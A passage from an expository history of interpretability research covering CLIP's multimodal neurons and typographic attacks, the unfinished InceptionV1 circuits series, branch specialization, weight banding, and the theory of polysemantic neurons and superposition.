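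Researchers could be misreading a neuron that seems to show a bad association, so Goh and colleagues also compared whole patterns of activation. They fed CLIP images of single words and subtracted the average pattern to remove what all pictures of black text on white have in common. For "terrorist", the most similar word that didn't contain "terror" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52. They added that a neuron for a sensitive topic doesn't make a model prejudiced, since a neuron for hateful content might help the model match a hateful image to a caption that refutes it. OpenAI expected the associations to persist in systems built on CLIP.

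### The apple labelled "iPod"

If a neuron responds equally to an object and to its written name, then adding the name to an image should affect the neuron as much as adding the object. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the model used text in images to classify them, and he proposed testing this as an attack. In the best-known example, the researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP chose "iPod" over "Granny Smith". They called this a typographic attack. It needs only pen and paper, whereas most earlier attacks on classifiers required a computer to calculate a pattern.

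Chelsea Voss measured how often such attacks succeed. She placed a word at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the top label changed to the intended one. Goh and colleagues gave these figures:

| Added text | Intended label | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
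| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The team reported a 97% success rate for its most effective attacks, but this was not typical, because it had searched for words that worked. Press coverage made the effect look even more reliable. Vice listed a poodle, a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and vaulted ceilings that CLIP classified as piggy banks once dollar signs covered them, but across 1,000 photographs the same attack worked about a third of the time.

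How the team found the words is evidence about whether it understood the neurons. Some came from a search through the category names, but others, including the dollar signs, came from examining what the neurons respond to. The team saw that neuron 1330 responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and concluded that adding dollar signs to images of other things should make the model classify them as piggy banks. The team had used a description of a neuron to predict a failure that nobody would have guessed from the model's accuracy.

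Rohin Shah, who had praised the circuits work, objected to the conclusion that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod. The picture shows an apple with a note on it, but the list of answers doesn't include "an apple with a note that says iPod". Because the model has to choose one category name, it may pick "iPod" even though its embedding also records the apple. Radford and colleagues had already shown how much the wording of the answers affects the results. ImageNet has two categories called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, and the name alone doesn't distinguish them. Averaging over 80 differently worded prompts raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points compared with a single prompt.

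Later work supports Shah's point. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) describes a learned token that, placed before the category name, makes typographic attacks much less effective. The method doesn't change CLIP's weights, so the image embedding must already have contained enough information about the real object.

But the objection doesn't apply to the measured success rates, which came from linear classifiers trained on CLIP's neurons with ImageNet labels and no prompts. Such a classifier must still choose one label, but it had learned from photographs which neurons indicate a Chihuahua, and the word "pizza" changed its prediction anyway. The problem has persisted. *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Miller Noever, 2021) soon extended the attacks from words to icons and concepts. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) photographed real objects with misleading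 labels, compared the pictures with versions that had the text removed, and found that the text still shifted the predictions of vision-language models significantly.

In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Stanislav Fort tested how strongly writing in an image affects CLIP's classification. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, CLIP's accuracy was 87.37%. When he pasted the correct word in his own handwriting onto each of the 10,000 test images, it rose to exactly 100%. Tiny, almost invisible changes to the pixels, calculated by gradient, could still switch CLIP's decision to any category he chose. Adding a sticker with a different word then usually moved the decision towards that word, and another round of pixel changes moved it back.

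Fort tested whether the pixel changes worked by making the writing illegible. When he allowed changes only outside the sticker, the attack worked almost as well as before, with 96% confidence instead of 98% in one example. When he allowed them only inside it, the attack often failed. So the attack doesn't work mainly by stopping CLIP from reading. He thought the stickers shouldn't count as adversarial examples in the traditional sense, which seems right, because a person can see why "bird" on a picture of a dog might suggest a bird. The pixel changes have no such explanation, and no one could predict them from the catalogue of neurons, a weakness the curve detectors shared on a smaller scale.

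### No neuron for San Francisco

OpenAI researchers ran their own photographs through CLIP and noticed that it could often recognize San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one. The city also didn't seem to break down into neurons for "California" and "city", the way jealousy had broken down into "success" and "grumpy". They concluded that the information must lie in the activations "in a more exotic way", either as a direction or as something more complicated.

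Finding *a* direction is easy in one sense. If the approximation above holds, then $Wx_{\text{text}}$ for the text "San Francisco" is one, and CLIP uses it whenever someone types those words. What the team lacked was a way to say what this direction is made of. It spreads over many neurons whose names have no obvious connection with the city. *Zoom In* had left open how to find such directions, and here was a capability that the researchers could demonstrate with their own photographs but could not explain. (Researchers later returned to CLIP with sparse autoencoders, which search for such directions automatically.)

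Goh told Fortune (2021) that the multimodal neurons were perhaps evidence that neural networks are "not as incomprehensible as we might think". That is a fair reading for the meaning of single neurons. The study's evidence includes optimized images, labelled photographs and drawn words, much like the evidence for curves. It also shows more than most of the InceptionV1 work about how the final answer depends on the neurons.

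The weights Goh and colleagues examined are almost all on the output side. For the ten curve detectors, the team had traced the incoming weights back through five layers to edges and then written a working copy by hand. They published no such account for any neuron in CLIP. They know that the Spider-Man neuron responds to the word "spider", but not how the network combines strokes into letters and letters into the word. So it is unclear whether the word and the costume reach the neuron along separate pathways, like the left-facing and right-facing dogs in InceptionV1, or merge several layers earlier.

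## 2021: what was still unexplained when the project ended

The study of CLIP came out in March 2021. On 8 April the team published the ninth article in its series on InceptionV1. No tenth followed, although the series page at Distill still has the line "Expect more articles". Nobody announced an end or published a final count. The closest thing to a final count is a slide from the 2020 CVPR talk, on which Olah put the total at about 10,000 neurons. He wrote that the team understood about 3,000 of them "quite well", with about 80% coverage of early vision.

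### How much of the network

Early vision has 1,056 neurons, and 80% of those is about 845. That leaves about 2,155 of the 3,000 for the rest of the network, which has some 8,940 neurons if the total is right. The team would then have understood about 24% of the later neurons. (This is arithmetic on round numbers. Olah did not give the figure himself.)

The total is doubtful, though. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the network, lists the size of every layer. The output channels add up to only 5,808, of which 4,752 come after early vision. Adding the 1,472 bottleneck channels and the 1,000 logits still gives only 8,280. If all 3,000 understood neurons are output channels, the share understood in the later layers rises to 2,155 of 4,752, or 45%. Olah doesn't explain on his slide how he counted, so the share could be anywhere between a quarter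 and almost half.

The team released its sorting of the early neurons as data files but no comparable list for the later layers, so its claims about roughly 2,155 neurons are hard for outsiders to check.

Most of the weights are in those later layers too. These sums come from the same table of layers:

| Part of the network | Output channels | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 to mixed3b | 1,056 | 0.65 million |
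| mixed4a to mixed4e | 2,896 | 2.68 million |
| mixed5a and mixed5b | 1,856 | 2.46 million |
| final layer | 1,000 logits | 1.00 million |

The early vision layers contain less than a tenth of the network's weights. About half are in the last two blocks and the final layer, where the feature visualizations of 2017 had looked mostly like nonsense. The project therefore looks further along when measured by neurons than by weights.

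"Understood" can also mean different things. For most of the 3,000 neurons, it probably means that the team had a name it trusted, based on pictures and photographs. For far fewer, the team could also explain from the weights why the neuron responds as it does. These include the ten curve detectors, the 15 high-low frequency detectors, the black-and-white detector, some boundary detectors, and the neurons in the dog-head and car circuits. The survey displays the strongest connections of every neuron in early vision, but these alone don't explain why a neuron responds as it does. The curve detectors are the only neurons for which the team wrote a working copy and compared it with the original.

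The copy has about 50,000 parameters, which is at most 1% of InceptionV1's total, or about 0.7% based on the 6.8 million weights in the table of layers. These percentages compare only size, because the copy is a different network that performs one of InceptionV1's functions. Writing its parameters did not explain the same number of InceptionV1's own weights.

### A week that became months

The team first estimated that understanding the curve family would take a week, but spent months on it. It initially worried that ten neurons were too narrow a topic for a paper, and later thought a complete investigation would take a book.

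One group working through 10,000 neurons, ten at a time, would need about 19 years at a week for each ten, or 250 years at three months for each ten. These figures are too pessimistic as forecasts, since the curve study also produced tools that later studies could reuse, and few families need 800 hand-labelled crops. Even so, the team needed either many more people or a much faster method.

By January 2021, when *Curve Circuits* appeared, the Slack channel had more than 600 members, twice as many as at the time of Olah's talk. But Distill's citation for the whole series, which is supposed to include every participant, names only nine authors, most of them from the original team. The series had described 10,000 neurons as a number that "a group effort could attack", but a group large enough to do so never formed.

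In response to the worry about labour, the team said that the months had gone into studying neurons in depth, and that the basics of a neuron family are usually easy to see. The team had understood the basics of the curve detectors the first time it looked at them.

That is true of curves, which have a familiar name and a shape that anyone can recognize. It is less true of the high-low frequency detectors, which had confused the team at first. And it fails for the units in mixed3b that the team had looked at and still could not describe briefly. By Olah's own figure, about 211 of the 1,056 early neurons remained outside the 80%. This was the easiest part of the network, and the only part where the team reports having considered every neuron. A quick look works when the neuron has a simple description, and nobody can tell beforehand how many neurons do. (Polysemantic neurons, with several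 unrelated meanings, are harder still.)

### Looking for organs

In 2020 Olah had suggested two ways to make the method scale. One was to study only how a new network differed from one that people already understood. The other was to find units larger than circuits, so that researchers could understand a network from the top down. The last two articles in the series took the second approach. The team compared what the earlier articles had studied to "tiny little veins" and suggested that a network might also have larger structures, comparable to a heart.

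Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found one candidate in the parallel branches of InceptionV1's compound layers. A neuron could in principle end up in any branch, but similar neurons tend to collect in the same one. All nine detectors in mixed3a that distinguish black and white from colour are in its 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons, including those for circles, spirals and S-shapes, are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of 480. If the neurons had been scattered at random, the probability of this would be

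$$\binom{96}{30}\Big/\binom{480}{30}\approx 2\times10^{-23}$$

which agrees with the article's statement that it is below 1 in $10^{20}$. The team drew up the category "curve-related" itself, and a category chosen after looking at the data can make a pattern seem less likely than it was. No plausible amount of choice makes up for odds like these, however.

Voss and colleagues point out that filter size can't be the whole reason. A 5×5 filter may suit curves better than a smaller one, but the 5×5 branch of the neighbouring layer mixed3a contains no curve detectors, and the one in mixed3b doesn't specialize in colour. They suspect a feedback loop during training, in which the first half of a branch learns whatever helps the second half, and the second half learns whatever it can build from the first. A small early bias towards curves would then grow.

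Do the branches create this division, or only make it visible? The team took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of an InceptionV1, which have no branches, and ignored their signs. It then decomposed the table of sizes into a few main patterns:

$$|W|\approx\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{T}$$

Each $u_k$ contains a score for every neuron in the first layer, each $v_k$ contains a score for every neuron in the second, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pattern. Neurons with similar scores tend to connect to the same neurons in the other layer. The main pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next seemed to correspond to spatial frequency. The same two patterns appeared in a copy of the network trained on photographs of places.

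This suggested that a first layer with four branches would split by frequency as well as colour. The team trained a small network to test this, and got two mostly black-and-white branches and two colour branches, at different frequencies. The prediction was roughly right, but it covered only the first layer, where researchers could already read the weights.

Knowing about the branches saves some searching. Gorton relied on it in 2024 to reduce computing costs, by looking for features in only one branch of mixed3a and one of mixed3b. But it doesn't explain what any neuron in the branch detects, and to show that a branch specializes, someone first has to name the neurons. The 5×5 branch of mixed4a seemed to specialize in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but the team could not put a number on this because it had no full catalogue of the layer. Mixed4a is the sixth layer, immediately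 after early vision. So in April 2021, more than a year into the series, the systematic catalogue still ended where the first survey had ended. (*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) later reported specialization in the 5×5 branches of all five mixed4 layers.)

Specialization was less clear in other networks. In the later layers of AlexNet, each branch seemed to contain dozens of small clusters instead of one clear speciality, and the team found it hard to be sure it wasn't seeing patterns in noise. Residual networks have no obvious branches, but their blocks add their outputs together, so one can think of the blocks as working partly in parallel. The team saw specialization mostly in very deep residual networks.

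### Stripes in the last layer

In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer, at the other end of the network. Ludwig Schubert had noticed that the weights into this layer form horizontal stripes, so uniform that he took them for a bug. The team reduced each neuron's incoming weights to three factors and showed them as red, green and blue. Nearly every neuron in the layer had the same kind of stripes, which also appeared in ResNet50 and VGG19 but not in AlexNet.

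A striped filter is sensitive to vertical position but not horizontal position. The team thought the stripes preserve information about vertical position that the next step would destroy. In InceptionV1, that step averages each channel over the whole grid, so the final layer doesn't receive information about whether something was at the top or the bottom of the image. AlexNet doesn't average, and its final layers can weight each position separately.

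To test this, Michael Petrov trained a simpler network, which also developed stripes, and changed one thing at a time. When he rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. The stripes therefore come from the photographs, where up and down matter more than left and right. When he removed the averaging step, the stripes disappeared. But without that step, the final layer needed 49 times as many weights, one set for each position on a 7×7 grid, and the network overfitted.

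When he averaged only along the rows, which preserves vertical position, the stripes disappeared from the last layer but appeared in the one before it, which the team had not expected. The two main changes had the same effects in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but in VGG19 the stripes remained even without the averaging.

These experiments are better than most in the series because the team changed a cause and observed the effect in several networks. They explain a property shared by an entire layer, one where almost nobody could name the neurons. But the result is about how the weights handle vertical position. It doesn't explain what a given neuron in mixed5b detects, or why that neuron counts as evidence for a fireboat.

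Petrov and colleagues called the small scale of circuits one of the method's major limitations and hoped that larger structures would help. They also thought that people who really understood neural networks should be able to design better ones, but were unsure whether interpretability had yet had any significant success of that kind. They had no change to recommend based on the stripes.

Of the larger patterns that the team found, only the rotated copies of the curve detectors had clearly reduced the amount of work.

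### The articles that never appeared

The team had planned three articles on curve detectors. The first covers their behaviour and the second their weights. The third, which was to compare them across models, seems never to have come out, leaving a gap in the evidence for universality. The team did publish a comparison for high-low frequency detectors, including their weights. But for curve detectors, the neurons it knew best, the public evidence is mostly that similar ones had turned up in other networks.

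The missing dog-head study, which Olah and colleagues had promised, matters more because it would have been the most detailed test of a circuit beyond early vision. Without it, the only evidence that the method works on recognizable objects is a diagram and the one experiment from Olah's talk.

Olah also mentioned several drafts by people in the Slack channel and unpublished work by Goh on comparing networks, which might have provided the other way to scale. The series also lacks a planned article on how to read weights across several layers without losing the effect of the ReLUs. Some of this work may have been nearly finished and some may have failed, but the public record doesn't show which.

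On 2 July, Distill (2021), the journal that had published the circuits work, announced a one-year hiatus, "which may be extended indefinitely". Volunteers ran the journal alongside their jobs, and several had burned out. For some early articles, they had spent more than 50 hours helping the authors with diagrams and writing. Olah and Cammarata, two of the main circuits authors, were also among those trying to keep the journal going, and they drafted the notice with two others.

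The dates don't fit well with the hiatus having ended the series. The last article had appeared three months earlier, and the editors explicitly allowed existing series to continue. Some of the team were by then turning to language models. Still, the notice describes a difficulty beyond the research itself. The editors had concluded that the main obstacle to articles of this kind was the effort of making them and the rare combination of scientific and design skill they require. They had also held back several articles by editors because critics saw these as self-promotion. They didn't say which articles, so it is unclear whether any were about circuits.

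### What would count as finished

The series never established how anyone would know when the work was done. In 2020, Olah wrote that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network. He thought that fully understanding just one, even with immense effort, would profoundly change the debate, and InceptionV1 was the obvious choice. But he listed how to formalize "fully understand" as an open problem.

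One possible standard is to apply the team's test for circuits, predicting the effects of edits, to the whole network. The predictions would have to come from the description alone, without running the network. This test is easy to run, and a description could easily fail it. But testing single edits is not enough, because edits can interact. In the dog-head circuit, removing one pathway also frees the other from inhibition, and removing both may have an effect that neither removal shows. With 5,808 neurons there are almost 17 million pairs, and far more groups of three. Any test has to sample these combinations, and a sample can miss a rare but important interaction.

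A second standard is to rebuild the network from its description, as Olah and Cammarata did for curves. If $A_N$ is the original's accuracy, $A_R$ the rebuilt version's and $A_0$ the accuracy of guessing, then

$$\frac{A_R-A_0}{A_N-A_0}$$

is the share of the performance that the description accounts for. This is harder to fool with a good story, because whatever the description leaves out, such as the curve detectors' robustness to colour and texture, is also missing from the rebuilt network. The small weights that the team set aside would count too.

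The way the description is written has to be limited, however, because copying all 6.8 million weights would give a perfect score without explaining anything. Average accuracy can also hide a complete failure on one category. With 1,000 equally common categories, a rebuilt network that never recognized a fireboat but otherwise matched the original would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Anyone worried that the unexplained few per cent of a network might contain something dangerous would want a stricter test.

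The strictest test of an explanation would be a proof, for example that the network gives the right answer for at least a certain share of some large class of images. An input of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colours and 256 levels each, can take $256^{150{,}528}$ values. That is far too many to check one by one, so the proof would have to use the explanation to cover many images at once. This would fit the team's hope of checking small circuits mathematically, but they did not attempt such a proof for InceptionV1 in any of the nine articles.

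It would probably have gone badly. Every description of a neuron is approximate, and the proof has to allow for the worst case at each layer. If each layer's description is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and the next layer can magnify an error by up to a factor $K$, then after $n$ layers the total error can reach

$$\varepsilon\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1})$$

With $K=2$ and nine layers, that is $511\,\varepsilon$, which would make most guarantees useless. The worst case also matters in practice, because the curve detectors are so sensitive to tiny changes in a drawing that a guarantee covering every curve would have to be very weak, even for those ten neurons.

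## 2020 to 2022: polysemantic neurons and superposition

Applying any of these standards requires a description of each neuron. For neuron 55 of mixed4e, the only accurate description is a list: cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues saw no hidden property that these share. Images optimized to activate the neuron show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately.

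A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. A neuron that responds to dog heads facing either way is not polysemantic, because both cases are dog heads. Neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity mixed selectivity. It was a serious problem for a project that gave every neuron a name. The earliest example in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) comes from a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues.

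The problem gets worse when we try to interpret the weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to a neuron in the next layer that also has five, there are 5 × 5 = 25 ways a meaning of one could affect a meaning of the other, but only one weight, or one grid of weights, for all of them. If neuron 55 has a large positive weight to some later neuron, the network may be using its response to cat faces, car fronts or both. Perhaps only one of the 25 connections is useful and the rest are side effects that other neurons cancel. A path through four such neurons has 5⁴ = 625 possible interpretations.

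In his 2020 talk, Olah listed polysemantic neurons among the open questions. He asked how common they were, why they formed, and whether anyone could detect them without looking at each neuron. He also asked whether there might be "hidden features" that nobody sees because they are always small parts of many neurons. These would be a worse problem than neuron 55, which at least looks odd, because a survey could give every neuron in a layer a sensible name and still miss them.

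### A car detector spread over dog neurons

One circuit suggested why a network would mix its features. Mixed4c has a clean car detector, which responds to wheels below windows. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping a clean car detector. Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them. They called this mixing superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks.

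A later layer could still separate cars from dogs, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that ten dog neurons each fire at 1 for their own kind of dog, and that a car makes all ten fire at 0.3. A later neuron can detect cars by adding up the ten activations and subtracting 1.5. For a car, the result is 10 × 0.3 − 1.5 = 1.5. For a dog that excites only one of the ten, it is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. A neuron that detects one kind of dog can subtract 0.3 from that dog neuron's activation and so output zero for cars. But a dog that excited three of the ten neurons would give the car detector 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, the same as a car, so the scheme works only if such cases are rare.

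A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. In superposition, features lie along these nearly perpendicular directions, so they overlap only slightly.

The evidence from InceptionV1 itself was thin. The weights show the car feature entering the dog neurons, but Olah and colleagues did not report whether later layers recover it. One could test this by removing the car feature's contribution from the dog neurons and measuring how many cars the network then misclassifies.

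### A network small enough to know the answer

Nobody has a list of InceptionV1's true features to check a theory against. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, including Olah, therefore trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they chose themselves (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). Most of them worked at Anthropic, an AI company.

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a shorter list $h=Wx$ with only $m$ numbers, and then reconstruct the original:

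$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx+b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. The dot product $W_i\cdot W_j$ says how much feature $j$ leaks into the output for feature $i$, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Training minimizes the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance $I_i$ of its feature:

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2$$

Without the ReLU, the network represents only the $m$ most important features, whatever their sparsity. With the ReLU, it does the same as long as most features are usually present. When the features become rare, it starts to represent more than $m$ of them.

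The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why. Suppose both features are equally important and each is present with probability $p=1-S$. If the network drops one feature and always guesses its average, the mean squared error is $p/3-p^2/4$. Alternatively, it can store the features in opposite directions, with $W=(1,-1)$ and no bias. Then $h=x_1-x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. These are exactly right whenever only one feature is present. When both are present they partly cancel, which costs $p^2/3$ on average. Packing is therefore better when

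$$\frac{p^2}{3}<\frac p3-\frac{p^2}{4},\qquad\text{that is, when } p<\frac47$$

At $p=0.1$, dropping a feature gives about nine times as much loss as packing both. Even if one feature is 17 times as important as the other, packing both still gives a lower loss at that sparsity.

Elhage and colleagues solved this case exactly and compared the solution with trained networks. They found that the best arrangement changes abruptly as sparsity and importance vary, which they called a phase change. This gave them some hope, because an abrupt change implies that superposition disappears completely under some conditions. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports a smooth transition in its small networks, so the abruptness may depend on the setup.

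### Five features in two dimensions

With only two dimensions for five features, the network represented just the two most important features when the features were dense. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart, so for arrows of length 1 the interference is cos 72° = 0.31 or cos 144° = −0.81. Suppose that only feature 1 is present, at full strength. The outputs are then:

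| Calculation | Feature 1 | Features 2 and 5 (neighbours) | Features 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the ReLU, no bias | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| after the ReLU, no bias | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 |
| with a bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| with longer arrows and a bias of −0.45 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes negative interference without weakening the real signal. A negative bias removes the positive interference too, but it reduces the real signal by the same amount. Lengthening the arrows to 1.2 restores a full-strength signal but not a weak one. A feature with a true value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 comes out as zero. The trained networks had a compromise of this kind, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer arrows.

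Serious errors occur when several features are present together. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, the last row's settings produce zero for each of them and 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent. At 90% sparsity, about 20% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one, compared with only 2% at 99% sparsity. The network gains a little on almost every input and occasionally makes a bad mistake. This improves average accuracy but is a poor trade for anyone who needs a guarantee.

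Elhage and colleagues also varied which features appear together. Features that never co-occurred tended to get opposite directions, while features that always co-occurred tended to get directions at right angles, where they don't interfere. The car circuit only partly fits this pattern. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so they are good candidates for sharing neurons, but in InceptionV1 both excite the shared neurons instead of pushing them in opposite directions. A ReLU after the shared neurons would erase anything stored as a negative value, and the simplest toy model has no ReLU there.

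### Calculating with mixed neurons

A classifier has to compute with its features as well as store them. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 hidden neurons. The obvious method, familiar from InceptionV1's boundary detectors, uses two neurons per feature, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 of the features.

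When the features were dense, every neuron in the trained network represented a single feature. When each feature was present 10% of the time, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all were highly polysemantic. At intermediate densities, the network had both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, as InceptionV1 does. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others.

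A researcher who looks at the inputs that most excite such a neuron will see only its main feature. The survey of early vision relied heavily on strong responses, so it could have missed secondary features. Such features might also account for some of the output of curve neuron 3b:379 that Cammarata could not trace to curves.

Elhage and colleagues took the result to mean that a real network may be noisily imitating a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. The number of neurons in the real network limits how large the imitated one can be. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of tasks, calculating $m'$ features takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons, though storing them takes far fewer. If we set the constant in this bound to 1, a layer of 528 neurons, the size of mixed4d, could calculate at most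 about 27,000 features, which still allows plenty of superposition.

### Why some neurons stay clean

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out which features would share neurons and which would not. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

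A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, each of the five features has a capacity of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 0.4, and their capacities add up to 2, the number of available dimensions.

The best allocation works like a budget. The network should give capacity to whichever feature would reduce the error most, until another bit of capacity is worth the same everywhere. Some features are so valuable that they reach 1 before that point, and some are worth so little that they get nothing. Only those in between share. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues solved, which squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU, a feature with importance $v$ shares if

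$$\frac{2}{k-1}\,\lambda<v<\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the threshold at which the budget balances. The kurtosis $k$ measures how much a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. For a feature that is usually zero and otherwise takes one of two opposite values, $k$ is simply 1 divided by the probability that it is present. If that probability is 10%, features share when their importance is between 22% and 100% of the threshold. At 1%, the range starts at only 2%. If features are present at least a third of the time, none of them share.

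This would explain why the team could interpret curve detectors so easily. Curves are common in photographs and many later neurons use them, so each curve feature may have been important enough to get its own neuron. If so, the best-understood neurons are the ones that superposition affects least, and success in interpreting them is weak evidence that the rest of the network can be interpreted the same way.

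### Mixing without a shortage of neurons

Polysemantic neurons can also form when there are enough neurons to go around. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper from 2024, attributes some of them to accident. Before training, the weights are random, and two unrelated features may happen to excite the same neuron most. Training then strengthens both connections. If $n$ features each start out with one of $m$ neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

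$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

With 500 features and 1,000 neurons, about 125 pairs of features would share a neuron by chance, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Training may separate some of these pairs, especially if the two features often appear together and interfere with each other. Pairs that rarely appear together, such as cars and dogs, are the most likely to keep sharing a neuron, and they are also the pairs expected to share one under superposition.

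The car circuit doesn't clearly show whether the mixed neurons result from superposition or chance, because a clean detector in one layer could still lead to a mixed neuron in the next by chance. The better evidence for superposition is that the car feature is spread over several dog neurons, since the simplest kind of accident would put two features on a single neuron.

Rotation is another possible cause. Suppose that two features $a$ and $b$ have directions at right angles, but that these lie at 45 degrees to the neurons. The neurons then compute

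$$h_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_2=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

Both neurons are mixed, yet there are only as many features as neurons, and $a$ and $b$ can be recovered perfectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the overlap between feature directions, without mentioning neurons. Rotation is less likely to fully explain mixed neurons in InceptionV1, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which favors features that line up with neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that features can still lie along combinations of neurons in such a layer, and adds another possible explanation for mixed neurons, redundancy that a network learns in response to noise during training.

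All of these accounts assume that a feature is a single direction. If the curve neurons read from one continuous surface, as Fel and colleagues later argued, then whether a layer has more features than neurons depends on how one counts features. A curve can have infinitely many orientations, so counting each as a feature would give any layer more features than neurons, but if the whole surface counts as one feature, ten curve neurons seem more than enough. Elhage and colleagues suspected that networks mostly use directions, but left open whether networks can also make good use of more complicated arrangements.

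### How many features a narrow classifier needs

InceptionV1 sorts images into 1,000 categories, but that number doesn't determine how many features it needs, or whether it has enough neurons to represent each one separately. Ten yes-or-no properties could in principle distinguish 1,024 categories. But the classifier can only use properties it can detect in photographs, where fireboats appear at different distances and dogs turn their heads, so it may need many more than ten.

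If each of the 1,000 categories draws on just five features of its own, such as a particular ear or the water jets of a fireboat, that makes 5,000 features, nearly ten times the number of neurons in mixed4d. If the categories are equally common, each of these features is useful in about one photograph in a thousand, which is far into the range where the toy networks put features in superposition. Categories share many features, which lowers the total, and much of what is in a picture is irrelevant to the task, but even a network with a narrow task can need more features than it has neurons.

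Superposition may also explain why neurons in InceptionV1's later layers were harder to interpret. Early layers detect features such as edges, which occur in almost every image, while later layers detect rarer features such as floppy ears. Elhage and colleagues report that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth, as their theory predicts if later features are sparser. This is weak support because the team had seen the pattern before the theory existed, and because later neurons are harder to name, which makes it easier to mistake them for polysemantic ones.

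Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks, but thought the pentagons and other neat shapes might be peculiar to their toy setup. They had shown that a network can pack features in this way and why doing so would be useful, but they had not measured how much superposition occurs in InceptionV1.

### Tests in real image models

No direct measurement of superposition exists yet, because it would require a list of the network's true features. The best recent indirect attempt, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), starts from the idea that an attacker can exploit interference between overlapping features. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising each of those by 0.05 changes it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, although each change alone contributes only 0.005. A network trained to resist such attacks should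 therefore use less superposition.

In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, it did. Gorton and Lewis then compared versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. For each version they trained a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned features. With the same number of features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more resistant networks more accurately.

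Gorton and Lewis interpreted this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation, but there is at least one. Training against attacks may make a network ignore fine detail. Its activity would then vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct, however much its remaining features overlap. Gorton and Lewis also acknowledged that they could not run the experiment in reverse, by changing superposition in a real network and measuring the effect on its resistance to attacks.

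*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gets around this by controlling how many dimensions the categories have to share. It trains vision transformers on small photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output that has as few as 20 dimensions for 100 categories, and compares successful attacks with the overlaps between categories. This gives much better control than ResNet18 does. But because the narrow layer forces categories to share dimensions, the experiment can't show how much sharing would develop without it. A variant leaves out the narrow layer and relies on weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, to compress the representation.

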